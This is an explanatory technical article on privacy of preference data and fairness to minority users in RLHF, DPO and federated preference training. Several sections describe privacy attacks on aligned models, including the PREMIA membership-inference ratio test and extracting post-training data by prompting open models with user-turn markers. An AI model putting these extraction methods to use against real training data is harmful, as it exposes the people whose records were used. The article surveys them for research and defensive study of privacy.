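# Privacy of preference data and fairness across users in preference-based alignment

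## How models learn from preferences, and what privacy and fairness mean here

Preference-based alignment is a late stage in training a language model, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on example answers that people have written, and then turns to comparisons. Developers use comparisons partly to save effort. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone have no single correct version to imitate.

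A person's choice between two answers to a political or ethical question can expose their beliefs or group membership, as *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes, so the data need protection. People also choose differently, so a model trained on everyone's choices at once may serve some of them badly.

### From a choice to a trained model

A preference record consists of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the one a person preferred. Liu and colleagues take theirs from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The label is a single bit, so it does not show whether the person chose the answer for the name or the advice, or how strongly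 they preferred it.

To learn from such bits, developers assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for its quality. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. The margin is the logarithm of the odds. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards.

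The developer then fits a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model by maximising the sum of log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all records. Each record raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other, with a weight equal to the probability that the model still assigns to the opposite choice. The weight is 0.1 for a choice that the model already predicted with 90% confidence, and 0.9 for a choice that contradicts such a prediction.

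Next comes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and which the developer trains to earn high scores. The objective contains a penalty:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model, normally the same model before it was trained on the comparisons. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model, which is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The standard algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, while limiting how much a single update can change the policy.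 The whole procedure, including training both the reward model and the policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean adding up over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. Bradley-Terry needs nothing except that difference. What is left is a loss for each record that mentions only the policy and the reference model:

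−log σ( β log [π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

So the developer can train the policy directly on the records, treating the task as ordinary classification. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment. Training this way affects privacy because every record acts directly on the model that the public will use, with no reward model in between.

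### One hundred users, two answers

Suppose 100 users compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and 90 prefer A while 10 prefer B. The reward model settles on a probability of 0.9 for A, where 90 pushes of 0.1 toward A balance 10 pushes of 0.9 toward B. The corresponding reward margin is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.2.

Two different populations can produce these data. In one, each of the 100 people would pick A nine times in ten and B one time in ten. In the other, 90 people would always pick A and 10 would always pick B. With one label per person, the records can't distinguish the two cases. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes a single preference mechanism common to all annotators, which amounts to assuming the first population. If the population is divided, a margin of 2.2 is too small for the 90 and has the wrong sign for the 10. No single margin can fit both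 groups, because one needs a positive margin and the other a negative one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more answers.

Training the policy can then make the imbalance much worse. Put the margin into the exact solution above, with a reference model that produces A and B equally often, and the trained policy favours A by odds of 9^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 that is 9 to 1, and the policy reproduces the split among the users. At β = 0.5 it is 81 to 1. At β = 0.1 it is about 3.5 billion to 1, and for practical purposes answer B no longer exists, although the reward model had recorded the 10 dissenters perfectly well. DPO has the same optimum, so it offers no escape. (Real models can also produce a third answer that suits everyone;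 the example leaves this out in order to isolate the conflict.)

Dissenting labels are often lost even before training. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that when several annotators label the same pair, the standard practice is to merge their labels by majority vote, which would turn the 100 labels into one label for A. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives a proof that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences, and describes the result as alignment with the majority that ignores the minority. Other methods of combining rewards, called aggregation rules, treat the 10 dissenters differently.

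### What privacy means

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, help train a shared model while keeping control of their own data, and a central server coordinates them. In the original design, each device computes an update to the model and uploads only that update. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system in which devices upload encrypted data instead. Only programs announced in advance and running in secure server hardware can decrypt it.

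Keeping raw data away from the server's operator does not guarantee privacy. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, 2024) surveys attacks that defeat the privacy of federated systems in many settings. The finished model can also leak data. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) points to attacks that extract training text from language models or determine whether a person's data were in the training set.

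Differential privacy addresses what anyone can infer from the result. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that any given result is almost as probable without a unit of data as with it. The developer has to choose the unit, which may be one label, one whole record or everything a user contributed. The randomness may come from flipping some of the labels or adding noise to the gradients. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more privacy.

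When δ is zero, ε limits how much a result can change an attacker's belief that a particular person is in the dataset, if the attacker already knows everything else in it. If the attacker initially assigns this a probability of p, the probability after seeing the result is at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)), by the formula in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). At ε = 1, a probability of 50% can rise to at most 73% or fall to at least 27%, and a probability of 10% can rise to at most 23%. No probability can move by more than about 24.5 percentage points. Starting from 50%, the upper bound is σ(ε), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, because ε and a reward margin are both measured in log odds.

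Larger privacy budgets protect much less than one might expect from such small numbers. The privacy blogger Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that at ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%.

The term δ allows for rare failures, and developers set it extremely low. Cho and Sun suggest reading it as the chance that the ε guarantee does not hold. Kazan and colleagues show that this common reading is not strictly correct and derive what does hold. In their example, a firm surveys its staff about a manager at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. A manager who starts out 50% sure that a certain employee answered "no" will, with at least 99% probability, end up between 48% and 52% sure. The common reading would put that probability near 100%, so the practical difference here is small.

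Differential privacy limits what a model reveals because of a person's participation, and by design it leaves facts about the population visible. If a private procedure reveals that 90% of users prefer answer A, anyone can guess that a given user prefers A and be right nine times out of ten. Differential privacy does not count this as a leak, because the same inference would have been possible if that user had not participated.

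Two properties make the definition usable in a long training pipeline. The first is post-processing, which means that further computation on a private algorithm's output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Training a policy against a privately fitted reward model therefore requires no further noise, as long as the training uses nothing else from the private records, including the prompts.

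The other is composition. If a procedure publishes two results, each with its own independent randomness and a budget of ε, the probabilities multiply, giving e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε), so the total budget is 2ε. Training takes many steps, and by simple addition a hundred steps at ε = 0.1 have a total budget of 10. A sharper theorem, advanced composition, lowers this to about 5.9 if we allow a δ of 10⁻⁵, but that is still far above the 0.1 of a single step.

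### What fairness means

Fairness across users concerns how well the model serves each person or group when their preferences differ. One measure is worst-group alignment, which is how well the model matches the preferences of the group it serves least well. A policy that always gives answer A satisfies 90% of the 100 users but has a worst-group score of zero. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the damage can accumulate over many such comparisons, so that a person in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

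Most research on bias in language models measures what a model says about social groups or how it treats people it is asked to judge, rather than how it treats different users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls fairness towards the person in the conversation "first-person" and fairness towards people whom a system ranks, for a loan or a job, "third-person". The study, conducted at OpenAI, compared chatbots' responses to the same prompts under different user names. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly between male and female names. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs overall, but in more than 2% when an older model wrote stories. Reinforcement learning had made such biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

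Even this first-person test, which detects whether a user's name changes the response, does not measure the kind of fairness across users that matters for preference training. A model that gives answer A to all 100 users passes the test but fails the 10 who wanted B, and a developer could remove every stereotype from the model without helping those 10.

Differential privacy limits how much the 10 users who prefer B can influence the model. When it protects each user's data with δ = 0, one user can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, and ten users together by at most e^(10ε). At ε = 0.1, the 10 users can make any result at most e^1, or about 2.7, times as probable as it would have been had they all preferred A. If training would then have had a 1% chance of producing a model that ever offers B, their preference for B raises that chance to less than 3%.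 The 90 users who prefer A have the same individual limit, but their limit as a group is e^9, or about 8,100. At ε = 1, the limit for the 10 rises to about 22,000, which hardly constrains their influence.

Privacy protection limits how much any one person can change the model, but fairness requires that people with rare preferences be able to change it. This raises the question of how small a group can be, and how strict the privacy guarantee, before a model can no longer meet both requirements.

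## What preference data reveals and whom a guarantee protects

A privacy budget of 1 is a strong guarantee if it covers everything a person contributed, but a much weaker one if it covers only a single click. The number means little unless we know what in the data is secret and who is trying to learn it.

### Labels, prompts and patterns

In some preference datasets, only the labels are private. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* gives the example of OpenAI's summarisation dataset, in which the Reddit posts are public, a model wrote the summaries, and the annotators contributed only their choices between summaries. Such choices are rarely sensitive, but others are. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe investment advisers who judge a model's recommendations, and whose labels can reveal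 their strategies and attitude to risk.

For someone using a chatbot, the prompt is usually more sensitive than the preference label. Cho and Sun illustrate this with a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about replacing a named drug. The prompt contains no name, but the age, job, region and rare diagnosis might together identify the writer. The model's answer is also sensitive because it repeats the diagnosis. The engineer's preference between two answers hardly matters by comparison.

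Cho and Sun therefore distinguish paid annotators, who judge text that someone else supplied and need their labels protected, from end users, who write the prompts themselves and need the whole record protected. A method that protects only labels would do almost nothing for the engineer with Parkinson's.

A person's labels can also reveal more together than any one of them does alone. Suppose that on every question, supporters of one party choose answer A 55% of the time and supporters of the other choose it 45% of the time. If someone is equally likely to support either party, seeing them choose A once raises the probability that they support the first party to only 55%. A typical supporter of the first party chooses A on 55 of 100 independent questions, and seeing all 100 answers raises that probability to 88%.

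It is uncertain how strong such patterns are in real labels. In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), a model learned a representation of each annotator from their labels, and these representations formed clusters of annotators that differed in demographics. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted traits of people who rated toxic comments. Accuracy was 63% for gender and 47% for race, and it stayed near chance for some other traits. But those predictions came from survey answers, such as which forums a person used, and adding the rated text made the predictions slightly less accurate.

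Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points in the PRISM dataset, where 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses. If knowing about a person barely helps predict their choice, then one choice should, on average, reveal little about the person. Many choices together may reveal more, so this finding is less reassuring for someone who has rated a chatbot's answers every day for a year than for PRISM's participants, who rated about 21 responses each.

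Free text, including prompts, is a richer source of information about users. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two language models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, and both reliably identified the writers' political alignment, even from posts that were not explicitly political.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of personal data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or health. An identifiable person's prompt about their own illness is plainly covered. It is less clear whether a preference label alone is covered, because any opinion has to be inferred from it.

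Fairness researchers often want data that could put annotators' privacy at risk. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges developers to publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, along with demographic information where they can do so responsibly. It argues that merging the labels can erase the views of some groups. But a file that links labels to demographic traits is also what an attacker would need to learn which choices reveal those traits.

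### Who could learn it

In ordinary preference training, the developer's server holds every record in readable form. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, note that releasing a differentially private reward model does not hide the raw records from the party that trained it. Federated training keeps the records off the server, but the updates that clients send can still leak data.

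Other clients are a separate concern because they receive the shared model, often after every round of training, and can compare successive versions. Members of the public see only the finished model. If its weights are open, they can compute the exact probability it assigns to any text, which is far more informative than reading its answers.

No single defence covers all of these observers. Cryptography can hide a client's message from the server, but the model computed from those messages still reflects the data. Differential privacy limits what can be learned from the model, but if the server adds the noise, clients must trust the server with their messages. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* assumes an adversary who sees the trained model and its intermediate versions, knows the prompt and both answers, and lacks only the label.

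### Testing a model for its training records

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed one for preference records, called PREMIA, which first appeared in 2024. The attacker already has a candidate record and needs access to two models: the aligned model π and a reference model π₀, ideally the one from which the alignment started. For each answer y to the prompt x, the attacker computes

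ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Training on a record should raise this ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. To test the whole record, the attacker subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's, and a large difference suggests that the record was in the training data. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

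They tested GPT-2 models of four sizes and several larger models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, OpenLLaMA and Mistral families. One dataset contained pairs of Stack Exchange answers, in which the answer with more votes was labelled as preferred. The other contained pairs of film reviews based on IMDB, in which the more positive review was labelled as preferred.

On Stack Exchange, the whole-record test scored between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven models trained with DPO. For the same seven trained with PPO, it scored between 0.51 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. The test still scored 0.88 when a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model was the reference for the 7-billion one, and 0.86 the other way round, so an attacker doesn't need the exact starting model.

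Results on the film reviews were more mixed. DPO scores were 0.69 to 0.77 for the GPT-2 models but only 0.50 to 0.56 for the three larger models tested, close to the PPO results. Feng and colleagues attribute the larger models' low scores to the ease of the task. Mistral-7B could distinguish preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after one pass through a fifth of the data, so it could succeed without memorising individual records.

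DPO would expose more than PPO because its loss contains the same two ratios as the test, in logarithmic form, and every training step pushes them apart for the records in the dataset. PREMIA therefore measures something very close to what DPO is designed to increase. Under PPO, the records affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

Feng and colleagues also derive bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy. Let a be the error in the estimated reward, b the error from having a limited set of prompts, and c the error from having a limited set of answers. On the training data, the bound is 2a for DPO and 2a + 2b for PPO. On new data, PPO's bound stays the same, but DPO's rises to 2a + 2b + 2c. DPO's bound is thus better than PPO's on training data but worse on new data, a pattern characteristic of overfitting, which membership attacks detect.

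This argument is suggestive at best, because a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error and the derivation leaves out the KL penalty that both methods use in practice. The experiments are better evidence, but their labels came from vote counts and sentiment, so no individual annotator's secret choice was at risk. A successful attack shows that a record was used, which could expose the engineer with Parkinson's but might reveal nothing new about an annotator who judged public text.

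### Evidence on text and labels

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) used the harder test of whether a model would reproduce its training text. They gave the model the beginning of a training example and counted the example as memorised if the model produced a near-copy of the rest and a control model did not. When the examples were used only to train the reward model, the final policy memorised 0.9% of them. Two other models, trained with IPO, a close relative of DPO, memorised 18% and 20%. This agrees with PREMIA, but the gap depends on the data. On a second set of examples, some containing invented personal file paths, IPO's rate was only 0.6%.

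The low rate for RLHF applies to the policy, not the reward model. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models trained on the file-path examples gave clearly different scores to the positively and negatively labelled ones, while a reward model not trained on them gave both similar scores. A developer who publishes a reward model may therefore reveal much of the information in its training labels.

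More recent tests still find leakage from DPO. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) adapted PREMIA to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The attack scored 0.80 after only 100 training steps. This estimate is rough because it comes from three runs with at most 100 training records in each test. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that differentially private fine-tuning did not sufficiently reduce the success of such attacks, while training on private synthetic comparisons brought it close to chance.

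An attacker can extract post-training text from a model without already having a candidate record to test. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted open models with only the markers that open a user's turn, and the models produced close copies of examples from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The result shows that small post-training datasets can be partly recovered from a model, although the recovered examples were not preference labels.

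*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* gives the most direct evidence on labels. It tests an attacker who knows both answers and guesses which one the person preferred by comparing the model's scores for them. Many guesses succeed because people's preferences are predictable, so the paper subtracts the attacker's success with the original model and the improvement on records outside the training set. After this correction, the attacker's advantage against ordinary DPO was 7 to 10 percentage points on three standard datasets. With label privacy at ε = 0.5, it fell below 1 point. These averages can conceal users whose records leak far more than most.

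### Four units of protection

Each choice of protected unit leaves something exposed.

| Protected unit | What may differ between the datasets | What an adversary may still learn | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | One preference label | The prompt and answers, and the pattern across a person's labels | An annotator who gives a few labels on public text |
| Record | One prompt, its two answers and the label | The pattern across a person's records | An end user who contributes one conversation |
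| User | Everything one person contributed | What a group prefers, and so what its members probably prefer | An annotator or end user who contributes repeatedly |
| Group | Everything a group of up to k people contributed | What larger populations prefer | A small community whose shared preference is itself sensitive |

Record-level privacy can fail badly for a frequent contributor. Lin and colleagues give the standard conversion, in which a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a fact that affects k records. For someone with 20 records, each protected at ε = 1, the total ε is 20, so their data could make a training result up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as probable. The conversion also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … (k terms), which in this example raises a δ of 10⁻⁵ to about 2,800. Because no probability exceeds 1, a δ that large guarantees nothing. An analysis designed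 for whole users can give a much better bound than converting the record-level guarantee.

Annotators have the same problem with labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore define user-level label privacy, which treats the text as public and protects all of one person's labels together. They show why the simplest method, randomised response, works poorly in this setting. It reports the true label with a fixed probability and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, that probability is 73%. If one annotator gives 100 labels and a total budget of 1 must cover them all, each label gets a budget of 0.01 and the probability drops to 50.25%, which makes the reported labels almost random.

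Two systems with the same ε may therefore offer very different protection. A guarantee of ε = 1 for labels is weaker than a guarantee of ε = 1 for users, and it usually reduces accuracy much less.

### What a whole group prefers

Even user-level privacy leaves the preferences of groups visible. In a large and divided population, this reveals little about any individual. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a question, a person's nationality is only weak evidence of their view.

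Differential privacy may not protect members of a small group from inferences about their views. In a religious community of 40 people, for example, 38 might prefer answers that advise against a certain medical treatment. Anyone who learns this from the model and knows that a particular person belongs to the community can guess that person's view with 95% confidence. The guess works equally well for a member who never contributed any data, so it is not a leak under the definition of differential privacy.

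Attacks that seek such facts are called property inference, and they target a statistic of the training data instead of a single record. Researchers have tried a related attack on a model aligned to survey data, aiming to infer the respondents' region. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) explains that property inference is possible because a model's behaviour encodes statistical properties of its training data. Its defence uses DPO to shift the proportions in the model's output towards a chosen target. That may work for a hospital that wants to hide how many of its patients have a certain disease. It is much less attractive for preferences, because changing the output means no longer giving the group the answers it wanted.

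Personalisation could make group preferences even easier to infer from a model. In an exploratory experiment, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained models on the preferences of synthetic Democrats and Republicans. Each prompt stated the user's party, so that a single model could learn to answer the two groups differently. If a model learns this, anyone can find out what it has learned about a party's preferences by claiming to belong to that party.

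A developer can protect the community of 40 as a group, but the privacy budget then has to cover all its members together. A user-level budget of 0.1 gives the group a combined budget of 4, so its shared preference can make a training result up to e^4, or about 55, times as probable. Lowering the combined budget to 0.1 requires a user-level budget of 0.0025. The community could then change the probability of any result by at most about 11%, which would hide its preference well but leave the model almost no way to learn it.

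## Training on preferences that stay with their owners

Federated preference training keeps records with the clients, but its privacy and fairness to users depend on what the clients send and how the server combines it.

### One round of training

The simplest design runs DPO on every client. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, proposed it under the name FedDPO. Each round has four steps:

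1. The server sends the current policy to a sample of clients.
2. Each of these clients runs a few steps of DPO on its own records, using a reference model that stays fixed throughout training.
3. The clients send their changed policies back.
4. The server averages them, and the average is the policy for the next round.

The average is θ = Σ pₖθₖ, where θₖ is client k's policy and pₖ is that client's share of the sampled clients' records. Apart from the DPO loss in step 2, the procedure is federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard algorithm of federated learning.

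Sending a whole language model back and forth would mean transferring a lot of data, since a model with 6.7 billion parameters takes up about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Ye and colleagues therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition to a matrix with d rows and m columns is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × m matrix, with r very small, so it needs r(d + m) numbers instead of d × m. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 8, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

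With LoRA, clients in the FedDPO experiments trained and sent 4.2 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, which came to about 17 megabytes per message. Two of the five clients took part in each of 100 rounds, so each client sent on average about 670 megabytes in total and received the same amount.

FedDPO did better than training on one client's data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, the original model scored 4.05, a model trained by a single client scored 4.35 and the FedDPO model scored 4.52. In a second experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, the share of harmful requests the model refused rose from 16% to 31% with one client's data and to 39% with FedDPO. But the clients held random portions of the same dataset, so they had no systematic disagreements, and the experiments show only the expected result that more data helps.

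*FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 747 people who compared chatbots' answers on the Chatbot Arena website. These users differed, for example, in how often they preferred the longer answer. Federated averaging raised the first-turn MT-Bench score from 3.96 to 4.44, while training on one user's data raised it to 4.12. These scores measure general quality, so they do not show how many of the 747 users would prefer the resulting model.

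### More labels, more influence

The weights in the average favour clients with more data. Users in the Chatbot Arena dataset contributed 13 records on average, with a standard deviation of 21, and the benchmark excluded anyone with fewer than five. A user with 130 records would have 26 times the weight of a user with five. If all 747 took part in one round, the weights would be about as concentrated as in an equal vote among 200 people. (This is the usual formula for effective sample size, the square of the total number of records divided by the sum of the squared individual numbers.)

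Unequal weights can decide which answer wins. Of the 100 users from before, 90 prefer answer A and 10 prefer B. If everyone contributes the same number of records on questions of this kind, A's supporters have 90% of the weight. If each of the 90 contributes nine records and each of the 10 only one, their share rises to almost 99%. But if the 10 are enthusiasts who contribute 27 records each while the others contribute three, each side has 270 records and training favors neither answer.

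Central training has the same bias, since it also counts every record once. Weighting clients by data size is the natural default because it makes the federated objective equal to the average loss over all the records. Giving every client equal weight instead is closer to one person, one vote, but then five hurried labels count as much as 130 careful ones. Federated training also adds a problem, because the server can't see the records and so can't easily check how many each client has.

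### When updates cancel

In most federated learning, clients have different inputs but would agree on the labels. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that with preferences, clients may give opposite labels to the same pair of answers.

In DPO, let v be the direction in parameter space that makes A more probable relative to B, and let h be the policy's current reward margin in favour of A. A client that prefers A pushes the policy by βσ(−h) along v, while a client that prefers B pushes it by βσ(h) in the opposite direction. At the start of training h is zero and both pushes have a strength of β/2, so the pushes from two clients with equal weight and opposite preferences cancel out. If 90 clients prefer A and 10 prefer B, the average push is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, in units of β, compared with 0.5 if everyone agreed.

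As training continues, the pushes balance at a margin of 2.2, as they do in central training. So if clients took only one small step per round, federated training would reach the same compromise and treat the minority no better or worse than central training does.

Clients usually take several steps before the server averages, though, which can shift the compromise. Suppose only the margin is trained, and clients train for a long time in each round. Starting from a margin of 2.7 for A, a dissenting client's copy might move by 4.4, to a margin of 1.7 for B. The same amount of training moves a majority client's copy by only 0.5, because the policy already fits that client's label. Ninety moves of 0.5 roughly balance ten moves of 4.4, so training settles at 2.7. The implied odds in favour of A are then about 15 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. In this example, communicating less often reduces the minority's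 influence.

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, analyses how such disagreement slows training. The result bounds the average squared gradient of the loss, which is zero when training has nothing left to improve:

2Δ/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²Eκ² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S

Here R is the number of rounds, E the number of local steps per round, S the number of clients per round and η the step size. Δ is how far the initial loss is above its minimum, L measures how quickly gradients can change, and ζ² is the noise from training on random samples of records. κ² measures the disagreement between clients, which is how far their gradients differ from the overall gradient.

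More rounds shrink only the first term. To shrink the others, the developer has to take smaller steps as the number of rounds grows. The bound then falls in proportion to 1/√R, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Jiang also gives a worst-case lower bound of order Eκ²/S, which would make the effect of disagreement permanent. That is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, which can get arbitrarily close to zero.

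The theorem covers a simplified kind of policy, and Jiang's experiments used five clients and a model of only 82 million parameters. In these experiments, six local steps per round worked much better than one because the step size was so small that the disagreement term hardly mattered. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much conflict between clients harms training. Even perfect convergence only brings the policy to a point where the weighted average loss stops improving, which can still leave the 10 dissenters with answer A.

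Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, found a worse failure. They trained a tiny model with five clients whose records came from two datasets in different proportions. Central DPO reduced the loss to about 0.42, but federated DPO stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, close to the loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) for a model that has learned nothing.

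Jiang and colleagues attribute the stall to differences between the clients' reference models, and resetting all the clients to a common reference every four rounds did lower the loss to about 0.62. But they illustrate the problem with two clients that have opposite preferences, and they write that training would not stall if both had the same reference. By the calculation above, it would still stall, because the two updates cancel exactly when the clients have a common reference and equal weights.

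### Local reinforcement learning

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, keep the reward model on the client as well. Each client k combines an ordinary reward with its own user's feedback,

Rₖ = Rₖ⁰ + λHₖ

where Rₖ⁰ might measure fluency, Hₖ is the feedback and λ sets how much the feedback counts. The client generates outputs with the current policy, scores them with Rₖ and improves the policy by reinforcement learning for several steps. It then sends only the change in the policy's parameters. In the main algorithm, the server adds the plain average of these changes to the policy, so every client has equal weight.

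Fan and colleagues prove that after T rounds with K clients, the average policy falls short of the best one by at most

(L/μT) · (initial shortfall) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) · λH_max

G and σ bound the size and noise of the gradients, H_max is the largest possible feedback value, and μ comes from a strong assumption about the shape of the objective. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with more clients. Neither change shrinks the third term, which grows with the weight on human feedback, so the guarantee is weakest when that weight is highest. This weakness probably comes more from the proof, which treats feedback as a bounded disturbance, than from any real harm in using people's feedback.

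The experiments used simulated feedback. In the first, ten clients learned to predict film ratings. Average accuracy rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds, but results varied widely between users. By the end, the correlation between a user's actual and predicted film rankings was 0.61 for the best-served user and 0.06 for the worst-served, for whom the model's ranking was almost useless.

In the second experiment, five clients trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68, matching or exceeding that of central training, although this was a single run. As in FedDPO, each message is the size of the policy parameters that the client trains, but the client also has to generate and score text, which takes more computing.

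### Sending a judge instead of a policy

Clients can also train a model that only judges answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call theirs a binary selector in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. It reads a prompt and two answers and outputs which answer is better, so it does the job of a reward model without giving scores. Each client trains on each of its records twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, so that the selector does not learn to favour an answer because of its position.

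In the basic method, FedBis, the server averages the clients' selectors over many rounds. It then generates several answers to its own prompts, uses the selector to label each pair, and trains the policy on these labels with DPO. The clients never need to run the policy, which can be much larger than the selector. In one experiment, clients trained a selector with 0.5 billion parameters, and the server used it to improve a policy with 7 billion.

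Wu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with 53 clients that each held one annotator's labels. Another model judged how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones. With the small selector, FedBis raised this win rate from 77% to 90% for the 7-billion-parameter policy and from 67% to 87% for the 2-billion-parameter policy. FedDPO left the larger policy at 77% and reduced the smaller one to 49%. Wu and colleagues suggest that FedDPO does worse because the clients' records contain text unlike the policy's own answers, whereas FedBis trains on answers the policy produced.

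The second method, FedBiscuit, handles conflicting preferences by training several selectors, each with a different group of clients. After a warm-up, the server periodically sends all the selectors to all the clients. Each client reports how well each selector predicts a few records the client held back, and the server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest error. If too many clients fit the same selector best, the server moves some to their next-best selector until the groups are equal in size. Finally, the selectors label the server's pairs of answers by majority vote.

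Grouping should reduce the cancellation of updates during training, but it does little for a small minority. With three selectors, the 100 users form groups of 33 or 34. Even if all 10 dissenters are in the same group, at least 23 of its members prefer A, so all three selectors would probably choose A. A minority of 34 could fill an entire group and would still be outvoted two to one. FedBis has a similar problem, because it gives each pair the label that the selector scores as more likely, so the policy can be trained as if users were unanimous when they are split 60–40.

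Grouping had a small, inconsistent benefit in the experiments. For summaries, FedBis usually did better, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the annotators' regular meetings to agree on standards. In a question-answering test with 200 clients, the 7-billion-parameter policy beat GPT-4 in 5.6% of comparisons with FedBiscuit and 5.3% with FedBis, a difference well within the margin of error. The smaller policy did better with FedBis. The labels in this test came from Reddit votes, and the clients differed mainly in the topics they covered, so it was not a strong test of conflicting values.

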